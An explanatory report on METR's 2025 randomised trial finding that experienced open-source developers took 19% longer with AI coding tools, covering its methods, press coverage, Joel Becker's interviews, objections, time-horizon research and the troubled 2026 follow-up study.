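# How Joel Becker's study of AI and developer productivity was received, explained and followed up, 2025–2026

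## The July 2025 study, its announcement and the first press coverage

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write, edit and explain computer code. By early 2025 they were widely used, and researchers who had tested them mostly reported gains: programmers worked 56% faster in one experiment and finished 26% more tasks in another. On 10 July 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

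Joel Becker and Nate Rush, both on METR's technical staff, designed and led the study. They studied programmers partly to learn about AI research. METR told possible participants that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up that research, since better AI would then produce still better AI at a growing pace. Anticipating this requires measuring uplift, which is how much more a person gets done with access to AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are an uncertain guide to uplift because they consist mostly of self-contained problems with automatic scoring. Researchers can instead ask people how much AI helped them, but the trial gave reason to doubt these self-reports too.

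### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer changes to. On average, they had spent five years on their own project and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects had strict standards for new contributions and were, on average, about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code long. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

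Each developer listed real work on the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large items into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Only after that did a simulated coin flip make the task either AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. This random assignment makes the study a randomised controlled trial, so a difference in results can be attributed to whether AI was allowed. Because the coin flip applied to tasks and not to people, each developer worked under both conditions, and a difference in skill between developers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Fixing the tasks beforehand also avoided a problem with earlier studies of real work, which had counted lines of code or proposed changes. AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done.

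"AI-allowed" meant that developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search and edit files, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models available. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used no AI in about 16% of AI-allowed tasks. Developers reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed the code. On tasks where METR had both a reported time and a recording, the two measures gave nearly the same slowdown (24% and 25%).

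The trial ended with 246 completed tasks, 136 of them AI-allowed. To get a single figure from them, Becker and colleagues fitted this regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI equals 1 for an AI-allowed task and 0 otherwise, and exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in time per task when AI is allowed. The authors call an increase in time a slowdown and a decrease a speed-up. They concede that this is loose usage, since speed is a rate, and a task that takes 19% longer means about 16% less work per hour. The forecast term adjusts for differences in difficulty between tasks. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder work on the AI-allowed side, where developers had expected tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. A plain comparison of average times would give a slowdown of 34%, which falls to 19% after adjusting for difficulty.

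### What it found

The developers' forecasts implied that a task needing 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the trial they believed it had taken 80, but it had actually taken 119. METR also gave outside experts details of the design and offered them money for accurate predictions of the result. The 34 experts in economics expected about 61 minutes and the 54 in machine learning about 62, so both groups were more optimistic than the developers.

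These are averages from a small trial, and the confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, is wide. METR (2026) gives it as 2% to 39% longer, or 102 to 139 minutes for the same task. If the interval included zero, the trial would not have settled whether AI slowed the developers down or sped them up. It only just excludes zero, and one of the alternative methods that Becker and colleagues tried gave a somewhat wider range. It is much more certain that the developers' beliefs were wrong, because 80 minutes is far below even the favourable end of the interval. They misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at around 0.6 in both conditions, and there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

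To see where the time went, the researchers labelled what developers were doing about every ten seconds in recordings of 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and sitting idle. However, the programmer and writer Steve Newman, who had early access to the study, notes in *Not So Fast* (2025) that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from this breakdown, partly because short videos were cheaper to label.

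Becker and colleagues then went through 21 possible explanations and found some support for five. One was over-optimism, since developers who wrongly expect AI to help will keep using it. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it performed poorly on projects this large and complicated. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to the code. Finally, the AI had no access to much of what long-standing contributors know about a project, because it has never been written down. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

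The evidence for ten other explanations was mixed or missing. One that became important later was that programmers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a study that took it away for half their tasks. That would be a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. No one raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not take part again for this reason.

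The paper also has a table of claims the authors do not make: that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it fails to speed up people in other occupations, and that it will fail to speed up these same developers in the near future. They regard the results as compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Choosing the headline

In an August 2025 post on science communication, METR described how it chose a title for the study's main chart, which it thought likely to circulate without the paper. It rejected the neutral option of reusing the paper's title because it believed that people who see a chart without a message will supply their own, usually with less knowledge of the study.

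That left two possible messages, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers". There were good reasons to choose the first. METR considered the overestimate the stronger finding statistically and the more likely to apply in other settings. It suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. Many of its researchers also thought AI was advancing fast and worried that the world was unprepared, so they especially wanted to avoid a chart that encouraged people to dismiss the technology.

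METR still chose the second. It was confident in the study's internal validity, meaning that the slowdown was real for these developers on these tasks, and felt that "overestimate" understated the result, since a developer who expects to save 24% and saves 5% has also overestimated. It worried too that if its staff were themselves too impressed by AI, playing down the slowdown would pass their mistake on to the public. The result was in tension with METR's best-known earlier work, on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes half the time. METR had published a steeply rising trend in that measure in March 2025, and it thought an independent nonprofit should be especially ready to publish a result that pointed the other way.

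Many readers had thought the trend in METR's time-horizon paper covered tasks of every kind, when METR meant software tasks that a computer can score. With that in mind, METR began this time with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as the chart's title and subtitle would hold, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of developers and tasks. This decision seems defensible, but it made the less certain of the two findings the headline. Most of the added context described the setting, so readers had to judge the uncertainty in the estimate from the chart's error bars and the sample of 16.

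### The Reuters story

Reuters, whose copy runs in newspapers in many countries, reported on the study the day it was published. The headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025), limits the finding to "some" "experienced" developers, and the first sentence adds that they were working in code they already knew. The story then gives the study's three central figures. Developers forecast that AI would shorten their task times by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the measured times were 19% longer with AI.

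Becker and Rush told Reuters that the result had shocked them. Before the study, Rush had written down his prediction, "a 2x speed up, somewhat obviously", which would have cut the 100-minute task to 50 minutes. His prediction was further from the result than the average outside expert's, and it is some evidence that the researchers did not set out to make AI look bad. He and Becker attributed the slowdown to the time developers spent checking and correcting the AI's output. Becker, who had watched the recordings, described its suggestions as "often directionally correct, but not exactly what's needed". This was the most memorable explanation offered in the first week, but it covers only some of the factors the paper lists. Reuters mentioned the developers' expertise, which left less room for AI to help, as background and not as a cause of the slowdown.

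Reuters reported that the authors did not expect a slowdown among junior engineers or people working in unfamiliar code. That is a little stronger than the paper, where they say only that their results are compatible with a speed-up in such cases. The story omits the number of developers, the confidence interval and any warning that the finding might not hold for newer tools.

The story ends with the question of why most of the participants, and the authors, were still using Cursor. Becker said that developers "have goals other than completing the task as soon as possible" and were taking a less effortful route, which the story compares to editing an essay instead of facing a blank page. The paper is more tentative, listing the trade of speed for ease among the explanations with unclear support. It reports that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, which suggests that they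 got something out of it, but they disagreed about effort. Some found the work easier with AI, and at least one noticed no difference.

### Other outlets

METR's list of major coverage from that summer includes TechCrunch, The Register, Ars Technica, Axios, Fortune and TIME. The articles varied a good deal in how much of the study's context they kept, and some gave more of it further down the page.

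The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) put both of METR's candidate messages in one headline and softened the first with "can". Its opening sentence limits the finding to experienced open-source developers. The body gives the sample size, describes the projects as complex and explains the adjustment for difficulty. The warning that new projects might go differently comes from a developer on the outlet's own staff, not from METR. Two days later The Decoder added the view of Quentin Anthony, one of four participants who had been faster with AI. His tasks took 38% less time, and he attributed the general slowdown to people staying too long with a tool that always seems close to a solution. The update is a useful reminder that the average hides variation, but the 38% figure is a weak measurement because the developers completed only about 15 tasks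 each.

Perrigo (2025) covered the study in a TIME newsletter item, *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees*. The headline has no qualification, and Perrigo opens by asking whether coding with AI could "slow you down", which addresses readers as if they were among the 16 developers studied. He gives the number of developers and the complexity of their projects in the next few lines. The researchers' warnings come in the last paragraph: novices might benefit more, people were still learning to use the tools, and the length of task that AI could handle was doubling every seven months. Perrigo also quotes David Rein, a co-author, who had doubted that the study was worth running because a speed-up seemed so obvious.

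The trade publication ITPro ran the most sweeping headline, *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, which goes on to say that the tools are "actually slowing developers down" without specifying which developers. But the line beneath it limits the claim to experienced developers, the fourth paragraph includes METR's description of the result as a snapshot of one moment and one setting, and the body quotes the paper at some length on what it does not imply.

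| Qualification | Reuters | The Decoder | Perrigo (TIME) | ITPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers | Headline | Opening | Body | Line under headline |
| Projects they already knew | Opening | Body | Absent | Opening |
| Sixteen participants | Absent | Body | Body | Body |
| Later tools may do better | Absent | Absent | Last paragraph | Body |
| Interval of 2% to 39% | Absent | Absent from text | Absent | Absent |

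A careful headline evidently did not mean that the rest of the article was careful. Reuters had the best headline but left out the sample size, while ITPro had the worst but gave the fullest account of the study's limits.

Some reports got the study wrong. Fortune's *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), an updated version of a story from 20 July 2025, describes AI tools as "brand new" to the participants. But 93% of them had used large language models before, though only 44% had used Cursor. The error suggests that the result came from beginners struggling with unfamiliar software, an explanation the evidence does not support in that form. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, a newsletter item for software engineers, wrongly says that some developers received AI tools and others did not. It also gives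 the number of tasks as 136, which counts only those where AI was allowed. Readers of that account had reason to trust the study less than it deserved, because in a trial that divided only 16 people this way, a few unusually fast programmers in one group could have produced the whole effect.

### Becker's verdict on the coverage

Becker was pleased with the study's reception. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he told Patrick McKenzie that he had expected the public to conclude "AI bad", or that AI was no use for software engineering. Instead he found that "things were well caveated" and that people had understood the nuances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes the paper as well received, citing favourable reviews, including Newman's, and an economist's replication of the statistics.

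Becker was right, judged against what he had feared. None of these outlets reported that AI was useless to programmers, and all of them said somewhere that the developers were experienced. He was also speaking of public discussion in general, and specialist commentary was often better than the news. Newman wrote on the day of publication that the one thing to remember was that people who report a gain from AI might be mistaken, a message METR had considered putting on its chart.

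The verdict is harder to sustain for the other things a reader needed to know. Becker gave McKenzie two warnings. The first was that the setting was very unusual, which almost all the coverage had mentioned in some form. The second was that most of the tasks dated from February and March 2025 and that he expected a great deal of progress, which neither Reuters nor The Decoder had reported. The Decoder reprinted the chart that shows the interval, but none of the four articles in the table mentioned its width in the text. Their readers learned that AI had made a particular group of programmers 19% slower, but could not tell from the text that the true figure might be as low as 2%.

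## Becker's interviews and talks, and his answers to objections

Becker first discussed the study in public on the technology talk show TBPN, the day METR published it. He gave a much fuller account the next month in his interview with McKenzie. Late in 2025 he gave a workshop and a stage talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, at AI Engineer Code, a conference for programmers who build with AI. On 27 February 2026 the Latent Space podcast published a long interview with him.

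*On METR's AI Coding RCT* quotes his shortest summary of the result, "our setting was weird". He told McKenzie that the same features made the setting both weird and interesting, and that they probably drove the result. For example, different parts of those large, old programs interacted in ways that an AI model could not easily detect.

### Why the team doubted its own data

When the first data arrived, the team thought it must be wrong. One reason was that developers were allowed to use AI but never had to, so they could ignore it on any task where they expected it to be useless. AI should then slow them down only if they used it when they would have been faster without it. They might do so because they misjudged the tool, or because they valued something besides speed. This is why the developers' over-optimism is central to Becker's account.

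The researchers watched many hours of screen recordings, looking for a fault in the experiment. Becker said that the developers were mostly working sensibly, and he saw no technique that would have helped them enormously. They could already use the ones he knew about, such as writing tests and having the model revise its code until it passed them. He suggested that they might have missed a gain from AI-powered autocomplete, though he stressed that he had no evidence for this. The older tool might have kept them more absorbed in a problem than typing instructions into a chat window did. Becker also acknowledged that there might be strategies he did not know, which he would have been unlikely to discover by watching the recordings.

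Becker's explanation centred on professional standards. Contributors to these projects want their colleagues to think well of their work, so they submit only very high-quality code, and they had to clean up or rewrite AI output that was merely on the right track. McKenzie suggested that much of this was a matter of house style, which language models imitate well, so the problem might soon shrink. Becker found that plausible but wanted to see it measured, because he had shared the outside experts' mistaken optimism about the trial. He also thought "style" should include whether the parts of a program work together properly, which affects how well the software runs.

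Domenic Denicola, who took part in the study, describes this kind of rework on his site, domenic.me. He maintains jsdom, a project of over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 tasks for the study on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. He was most surprised by how badly Cursor's agent matched the existing code. When he had it write tests, it did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered, and it made up new scenarios instead of reproducing the one a user had reported. He refined his instructions until the agent could write three or four acceptable tests in a row, but its output eventually deteriorated and he had to start a new session.

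Two of his AI-allowed tasks ran far over his estimates. A performance improvement that he expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours, and so did a batch of tests that he expected to take one hour. He wondered whether the coin flips had been unlucky, but decided that the average over all the developers was a better guide than his own experience, since he had overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, whether or not AI was allowed. After rereading his notes, he was not surprised that AI had slowed him down while feeling like a speed-up. He had treated getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible as a game, and found it more fun than writing similar code over and over.

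### Self-reports and the question behind the study

Becker concluded from the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured that developers' estimates of how much AI helps them were unreliable. He did not say that people always overestimate the help, because the trial was too small to show that. When McKenzie described a job that he had expected to take eight hours and had finished in 37 minutes with AI, Becker joked that he now had some reason to doubt McKenzie's self-reports, and added that he doubted his own too. Becker had done most of his work on the study in Cursor, and believed that it had helped.

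McKenzie had a record of the 37 minutes, but the eight hours was a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. Every self-reported speed-up includes a guess of this kind. The trial replaced that guess with measured times from tasks done without AI.

Self-reports are also the obvious way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, the question behind the study. On Latent Space, Becker said that METR had become less concerned about AI systems that might set themselves up and acquire resources on their own, and more concerned about a "capabilities explosion" inside an AI company, in which models build better models at an accelerating rate. He would worry most if research were fully automated. Automating 90% would not be enough, since people would still have to do the rest, which might include replacing failed chips in a data centre or calling the water company when the cooling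 breaks down. He knew of no benchmarks for such work, so he expected full automation to come later than some of his colleagues did.

Benchmarks have another weakness for this purpose. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can barely rise, and Becker told McKenzie that this was happening faster and faster. A trial that measures working time can still distinguish people who work twice as fast with AI from people who work 1.5 times as fast. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate AI's effect on the company's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

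### Were the developers still learning?

The most common objection was that the participants did not yet know how to use the tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued two days after publication that AI-assisted coding has a much steeper learning curve than most people expect. Most of the participants were new to Cursor, and three-quarters were slower with AI, but the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster. In Willison's view, the study mainly measured how much people slow down while they change how they work.

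In a reply that Willison published, Rush argued that inexperience with the tools could not explain why this trial had come out differently from some earlier ones, which had found speed-ups among developers with no more experience of their tools than this trial's participants. Nearly all the participants were used to prompting language models, the only skill that most outside reviewers had asked about before they knew the result. The expert forecasters also knew how experienced the developers were and still expected a large speed-up. Rush added that heavy users of AI may get worse at programming without it. A trial of such people could show a bigger speed-up even if they were no faster with AI than other developers, because their unaided work would be slower.

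These replies weaken the claim that inexperience by itself caused the slowdown. They do not show that experts in the tools would also have been slowed down. Rush agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the study could not test. In his conference talk, Becker was similarly sceptical of the learning explanation but left it among the unclear ones, with evidence on both sides.

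Participants' accounts are also divided. Denicola had little experience with coding agents, because Google, his employer, barred him from using most outside AI tools at work. He doubted that this had mattered much, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn and thought METR's short training was enough. But he thought daily users could get more out of agents by writing project-specific instructions, which he had not considered worth the effort for nine tasks. He expected larger gains from running several agents at once and reviewing their work in turn, which the study could not measure because participants worked on one task at a time.

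Quentin Anthony, whose tasks took 38% less time with AI, put more weight on how people use the tools. In an interview for Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings*, he argued for using AI selectively, on tasks it handles well, and discussed "context rot", in which a model's output gets worse as a conversation grows longer. Denicola's test-writing sessions seem to have gone wrong this way, so knowing when to start a new conversation may be part of the skill Willison had in mind.

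Anthony's result cannot settle the matter, however. When the Latent Space hosts called him the only participant whom AI had made more productive, Becker replied that "we don't measure developer effects very precisely". The hosts were also wrong, since three other participants had been faster with AI. A rough calculation supports Becker's point. The trial's interval of 2% to 39% more time with AI is based on 246 tasks. With about 15 tasks of similar variability, the interval would be about four times as wide on the researchers' logarithmic scale. Anthony's true effect could then lie between 67% less time and 16% more. His result was also the best of the 16, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. The same caution applies to the developer with 50 hours of Cursor experience, whose result is the trial's only evidence on the effect of long practice.

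### Pay, sample size and other settings

Another objection was that METR paid the developers by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. Becker said in his talk that METR chose hourly pay to resemble ordinary employment, and that nothing in the recordings persuaded him that people were dawdling. METR also paid by the hour whether or not a task allowed AI, so hourly pay could have produced a slowdown only if it made people dawdle more when they had AI. This is possible, for instance if they waited idly for its output.

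The small sample is a more serious limitation. Becker answered that a small study should change people's beliefs only a little, and that METR was continuing the experiment and planning larger ones.

Another reason for caution is that the trial's confidence interval accounts only for chance variation within that trial. The true effect of AI might be different with other developers, projects and tools, and more tasks from the same developers would not remove that uncertainty. Suppose that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, which is comparable to the variation among economic trials of the same question. With no other evidence, the chance that AI slows developers down on average across settings would be only about 70%. A new trial could easily find that a task needing 100 minutes without AI took anywhere from 50 to 280 minutes with it.

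That range is so wide because it leaves out everything else known about AI and programming, and assuming less variation would narrow it. Even so, it explains how the study could be right about its 16 developers while many other programmers truthfully reported large gains. It also means that a different result in a later trial would not alone show that the tools had improved.

### How a slowdown fits with rising time horizons

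Becker's conference talk was mainly about how to reconcile two of METR's findings. Its time-horizon research showed AI models completing increasingly long tasks, while its trial showed AI making good programmers slower.

METR finds a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, but Becker said on Latent Space that people often mistake it for how long a model can work on its own.

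Read this way, the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, succeeded at nearly all METR tasks that took people four minutes or less, and the best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The developers expected their tasks to take nearly two hours on average without AI. By METR's measure, a model working alone would have failed more than half the time at a typical task of that length. The developers could still have gained by giving it smaller pieces of the work, but they would have had to check each piece.

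Becker also gave several reasons why real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. One is that AI often lacks context. METR times people who have the right skills but are new to the task, like an engineer in the first week of a job, and it includes only tasks that such a person could complete with the information provided. Becker said on Latent Space that this excludes a lot of real work, because that work depends on knowledge nobody has written down. The developers in the trial had years of such knowledge, which made them much faster than a newcomer would have been and so harder for AI to help.

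METR's tasks are also tidier, with clear goals, little contact with the outside world, and results that a computer can usually score. In real projects, passing automatic tests is only part of what makes a change good enough for maintainers to merge, or accept into the project. Becker told McKenzie in August 2025 that he wanted to investigate this difference. The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) later reported METR's finding that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real open-source bugs. The maintainers objected to code quality and breaches of project conventions, which were also Denicola's complaints.

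Becker also suggested that AI might need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking. Those figures were a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer who does not know which half of the output is wrong has to check all of it. And if AI can do only the first half of a job, the developer may have to work out what it did before continuing, and might have been quicker doing the whole job. Finally, METR puts a lot of effort and computing power into getting the best performance from each model, and Cursor may have got less out of the same models.

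These explanations are compatible, and the trial was too small to show how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest for the gap between code that passes tests and code that is fit to merge, because METR has since measured it directly.

### Time horizons in November 2026

The time horizons in Becker's talks and interviews are now well out of date. In late 2025 he put the horizon at about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for o1-preview, both released in 2024. By January 2026, when METR's David Rein discussed the measure in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached four hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* says this jump came sooner than its author had expected. Becker said on Latent Space that he had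 believed horizons were doubling every seven months, but that Opus 4.5 fitted a four-month doubling better.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

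The difference between tidy tasks and real work remains. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America also reports. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI published data on its own researchers' work the same week, in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

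In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times longer when estimated from benchmarks than it is in OpenAI's internal work. His benchmark estimate for the best models as of 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Both figures are doubtful, because Naam had to convert a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons. But Becker's explanations give reason to expect a large gap, and such a gap is compatible with rapid progress in real work. The tasks that OpenAI's agents now finish alone nearly half the time are longer than the typical task in the 2025 study, where skilled programmers took longer with AI's help than without it.

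## The attempt to repeat the study and what replaced it

When METR published the 2025 study, it said it would keep using the method to track how AI's effect on developers changed. The second study began that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Together, the 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

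The procedure was the same as before, but many developers now used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task from written instructions. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

On 24 February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not consider them reliable.

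| Study and group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows by itself that AI saved time. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is somewhat stronger. A rough calculation that treats the first two rows as independent estimates for the same people gives a 31% fall in the ratio of time per task with AI to time without it, with an interval of about 5% to 50%. However, only ten of the 16 developers came back, and they were paid a third as much and had more reason to be choosy about their tasks.

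### Why METR distrusted the data

By late 2025, heavy users of AI were avoiding the trial, as the 2025 paper had suggested they might. METR found that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study was losing the people who expected the most from AI. One of the original participants was "torn" between helping with the research and using AI.

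Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI and two that would each take 20 hours, or 56 hours in total. AI cuts the time for each small task by 5% and brings each big task down to 2 hours, so the whole workload takes 19.2 hours, about a third as long. But if the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial will find a saving of 5%. That figure would be correct for those tasks but not for the whole workload, because random assignment can make the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

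METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. That limits the bias only if the missing tasks are not too different from the rest. In the example, only two tasks in ten are missing, but including them would raise the average saving per task from 5% to 39% on the logarithmic scale that METR uses.

A reanalysis of the data METR released found that AI cut the time tasks took by about 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, against 5% on the others, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. The overall saving rose to about 20% under the assumption that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data. These figures have no confidence intervals, and the one-hour cut-off was chosen after some experimentation with the data. They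 also cannot show what happened on tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as the 20-hour jobs in the example.

Some problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the AI-disallowed tasks. This is a more basic fault than withholding tasks beforehand, because the two groups of finished tasks may no longer be comparable. If developers gave up on the hardest AI-disallowed tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Other developers struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. For some, the quality of the work or the amount of testing and documentation also depended on whether they had AI. METR judged these problems less severe than the selection effects.

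METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This follows from the selection effects, but errors in reported time and differences in quality could bias the result in either direction. METR attributed the selection mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, but accepted that lower pay had probably contributed. Because METR changed the pay at the same time as the tools improved, the study cannot separate the two causes.

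Becker made similar points on Latent Space, in an interview published three days after the update. He said that in early 2025 developers had given the researchers practically all their issues, and few worked on several at once. Many now did, and a trial that assigns one task at a time has no obvious way to capture this. He suggested the ideal trial would randomise whole companies to use AI or not, then compare their profits or valuations. He had some ideas for more practical designs, but thought "repeating the same one does seem tricky".

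### The mistaken 18% figure

Rob Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts claiming that the update showed an 18% productivity boost, and pointed out that METR had called the data unreliable. The figure covers only the ten returning developers, not the 47 new ones. It is also a reduction in time per task, which, if accurate, would mean about 22% more work per hour.

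Bowley's correction slightly overstates the problem. He writes that developers will no longer work without AI, but METR found selection among a minority of them. He also writes that METR could not complete the experiment, although it had data on more than 800 tasks. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regarded the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

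*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic analysis of AI research, leaves out the second study's data because developers submitted tasks selectively and reported their time unreliably.

### METR's alternatives

In its February update, METR proposed six ways to continue. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would accept working without AI. Another was to randomise developers instead of tasks, with each person using AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same fixed task, study records of how people use AI, write better questionnaires, or keep testing what AI agents can do on their own.

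By the end of November 2026, METR had published work using the last four approaches, but no results from an intensive experiment or from a trial in which some developers always used AI and others never did. It continued its tests of AI agents in its time-horizon research.

Becker was the first-named contributor to the February update. He was then on METR's staff, and told Latent Space that he had more expertise in measuring AI capabilities than in modelling threats. Other researchers wrote the transcript analysis, the formal paper on task substitution and the report on the fixed-task pilot described below.

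METR had already tried using records of AI use. A week before the update, its staff member Amy Deng published *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), which examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, measured as the total of all ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

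The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. Deng treats these as soft upper bounds on how much AI raised each person's productivity. The model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but they were mostly longer, and only 34 human estimates were available for comparison. The method also leaves out work done without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings would be measured at 4x, though their overall gain is 2.5x. A ten-minute period without a message counts as no time, even if the person spent it checking the agent's code.

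The analysis also gives a reason to think that the trials understated AI's effect. The person with the highest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is only a correlation among seven people, but it fits Becker's concern about trials that assign one task at a time.

### Speed gain and value gain

Deng was also cautious because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In one set of eight code changes, an employee would have skipped 3.5 without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it. Counting all those hours as saved exaggerates the benefit, since the employee would never have spent them.

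The speed gain is how much faster AI makes a given set of tasks, and the value gain is how much more valuable a person's total work becomes. Becker illustrated the difference on Latent Space with his own side projects. He could not have done them without AI, so the speed-up was in a sense infinite, but they were worth less to him than the work he had already been doing. He still thought AI was probably speeding up people at AI companies significantly.

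METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) makes the distinction precise. It defines old tasks as those a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, and new tasks as those the person does afterwards. There is then reason to expect that:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

The lower limit holds because people can always use AI to do more of their old work, so they should switch to other tasks only if those are worth more. The upper limit holds because they could already have done the new mix of tasks without AI, only more slowly, and they preferred something else. If AI makes the new mix three times as fast, it should therefore at most triple the value of their work, assuming that twice as much of the same work is worth twice as much.

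Suppose the developer in the earlier example would never have spent 20 hours on either of the big tasks. The speed gain is 1.05x on the old tasks, which fall from 16 hours to 15.2, and 2.9x on the new ones, which fall from 56 hours to 19.2. The value gain is between these two figures. It is near 1.05x if the big tasks were pleasant extras, and higher if they were important but would previously have taken too long. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call work on which the speed gain far exceeds the value gain "Cadillac tasks".

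The second study probably underestimated the speed gain because some tasks were missing, but including them would not have let METR measure the gain in value. A developer who correctly reports finishing a job ten times faster could still be wrong to conclude that AI had made the day's work ten times as valuable.

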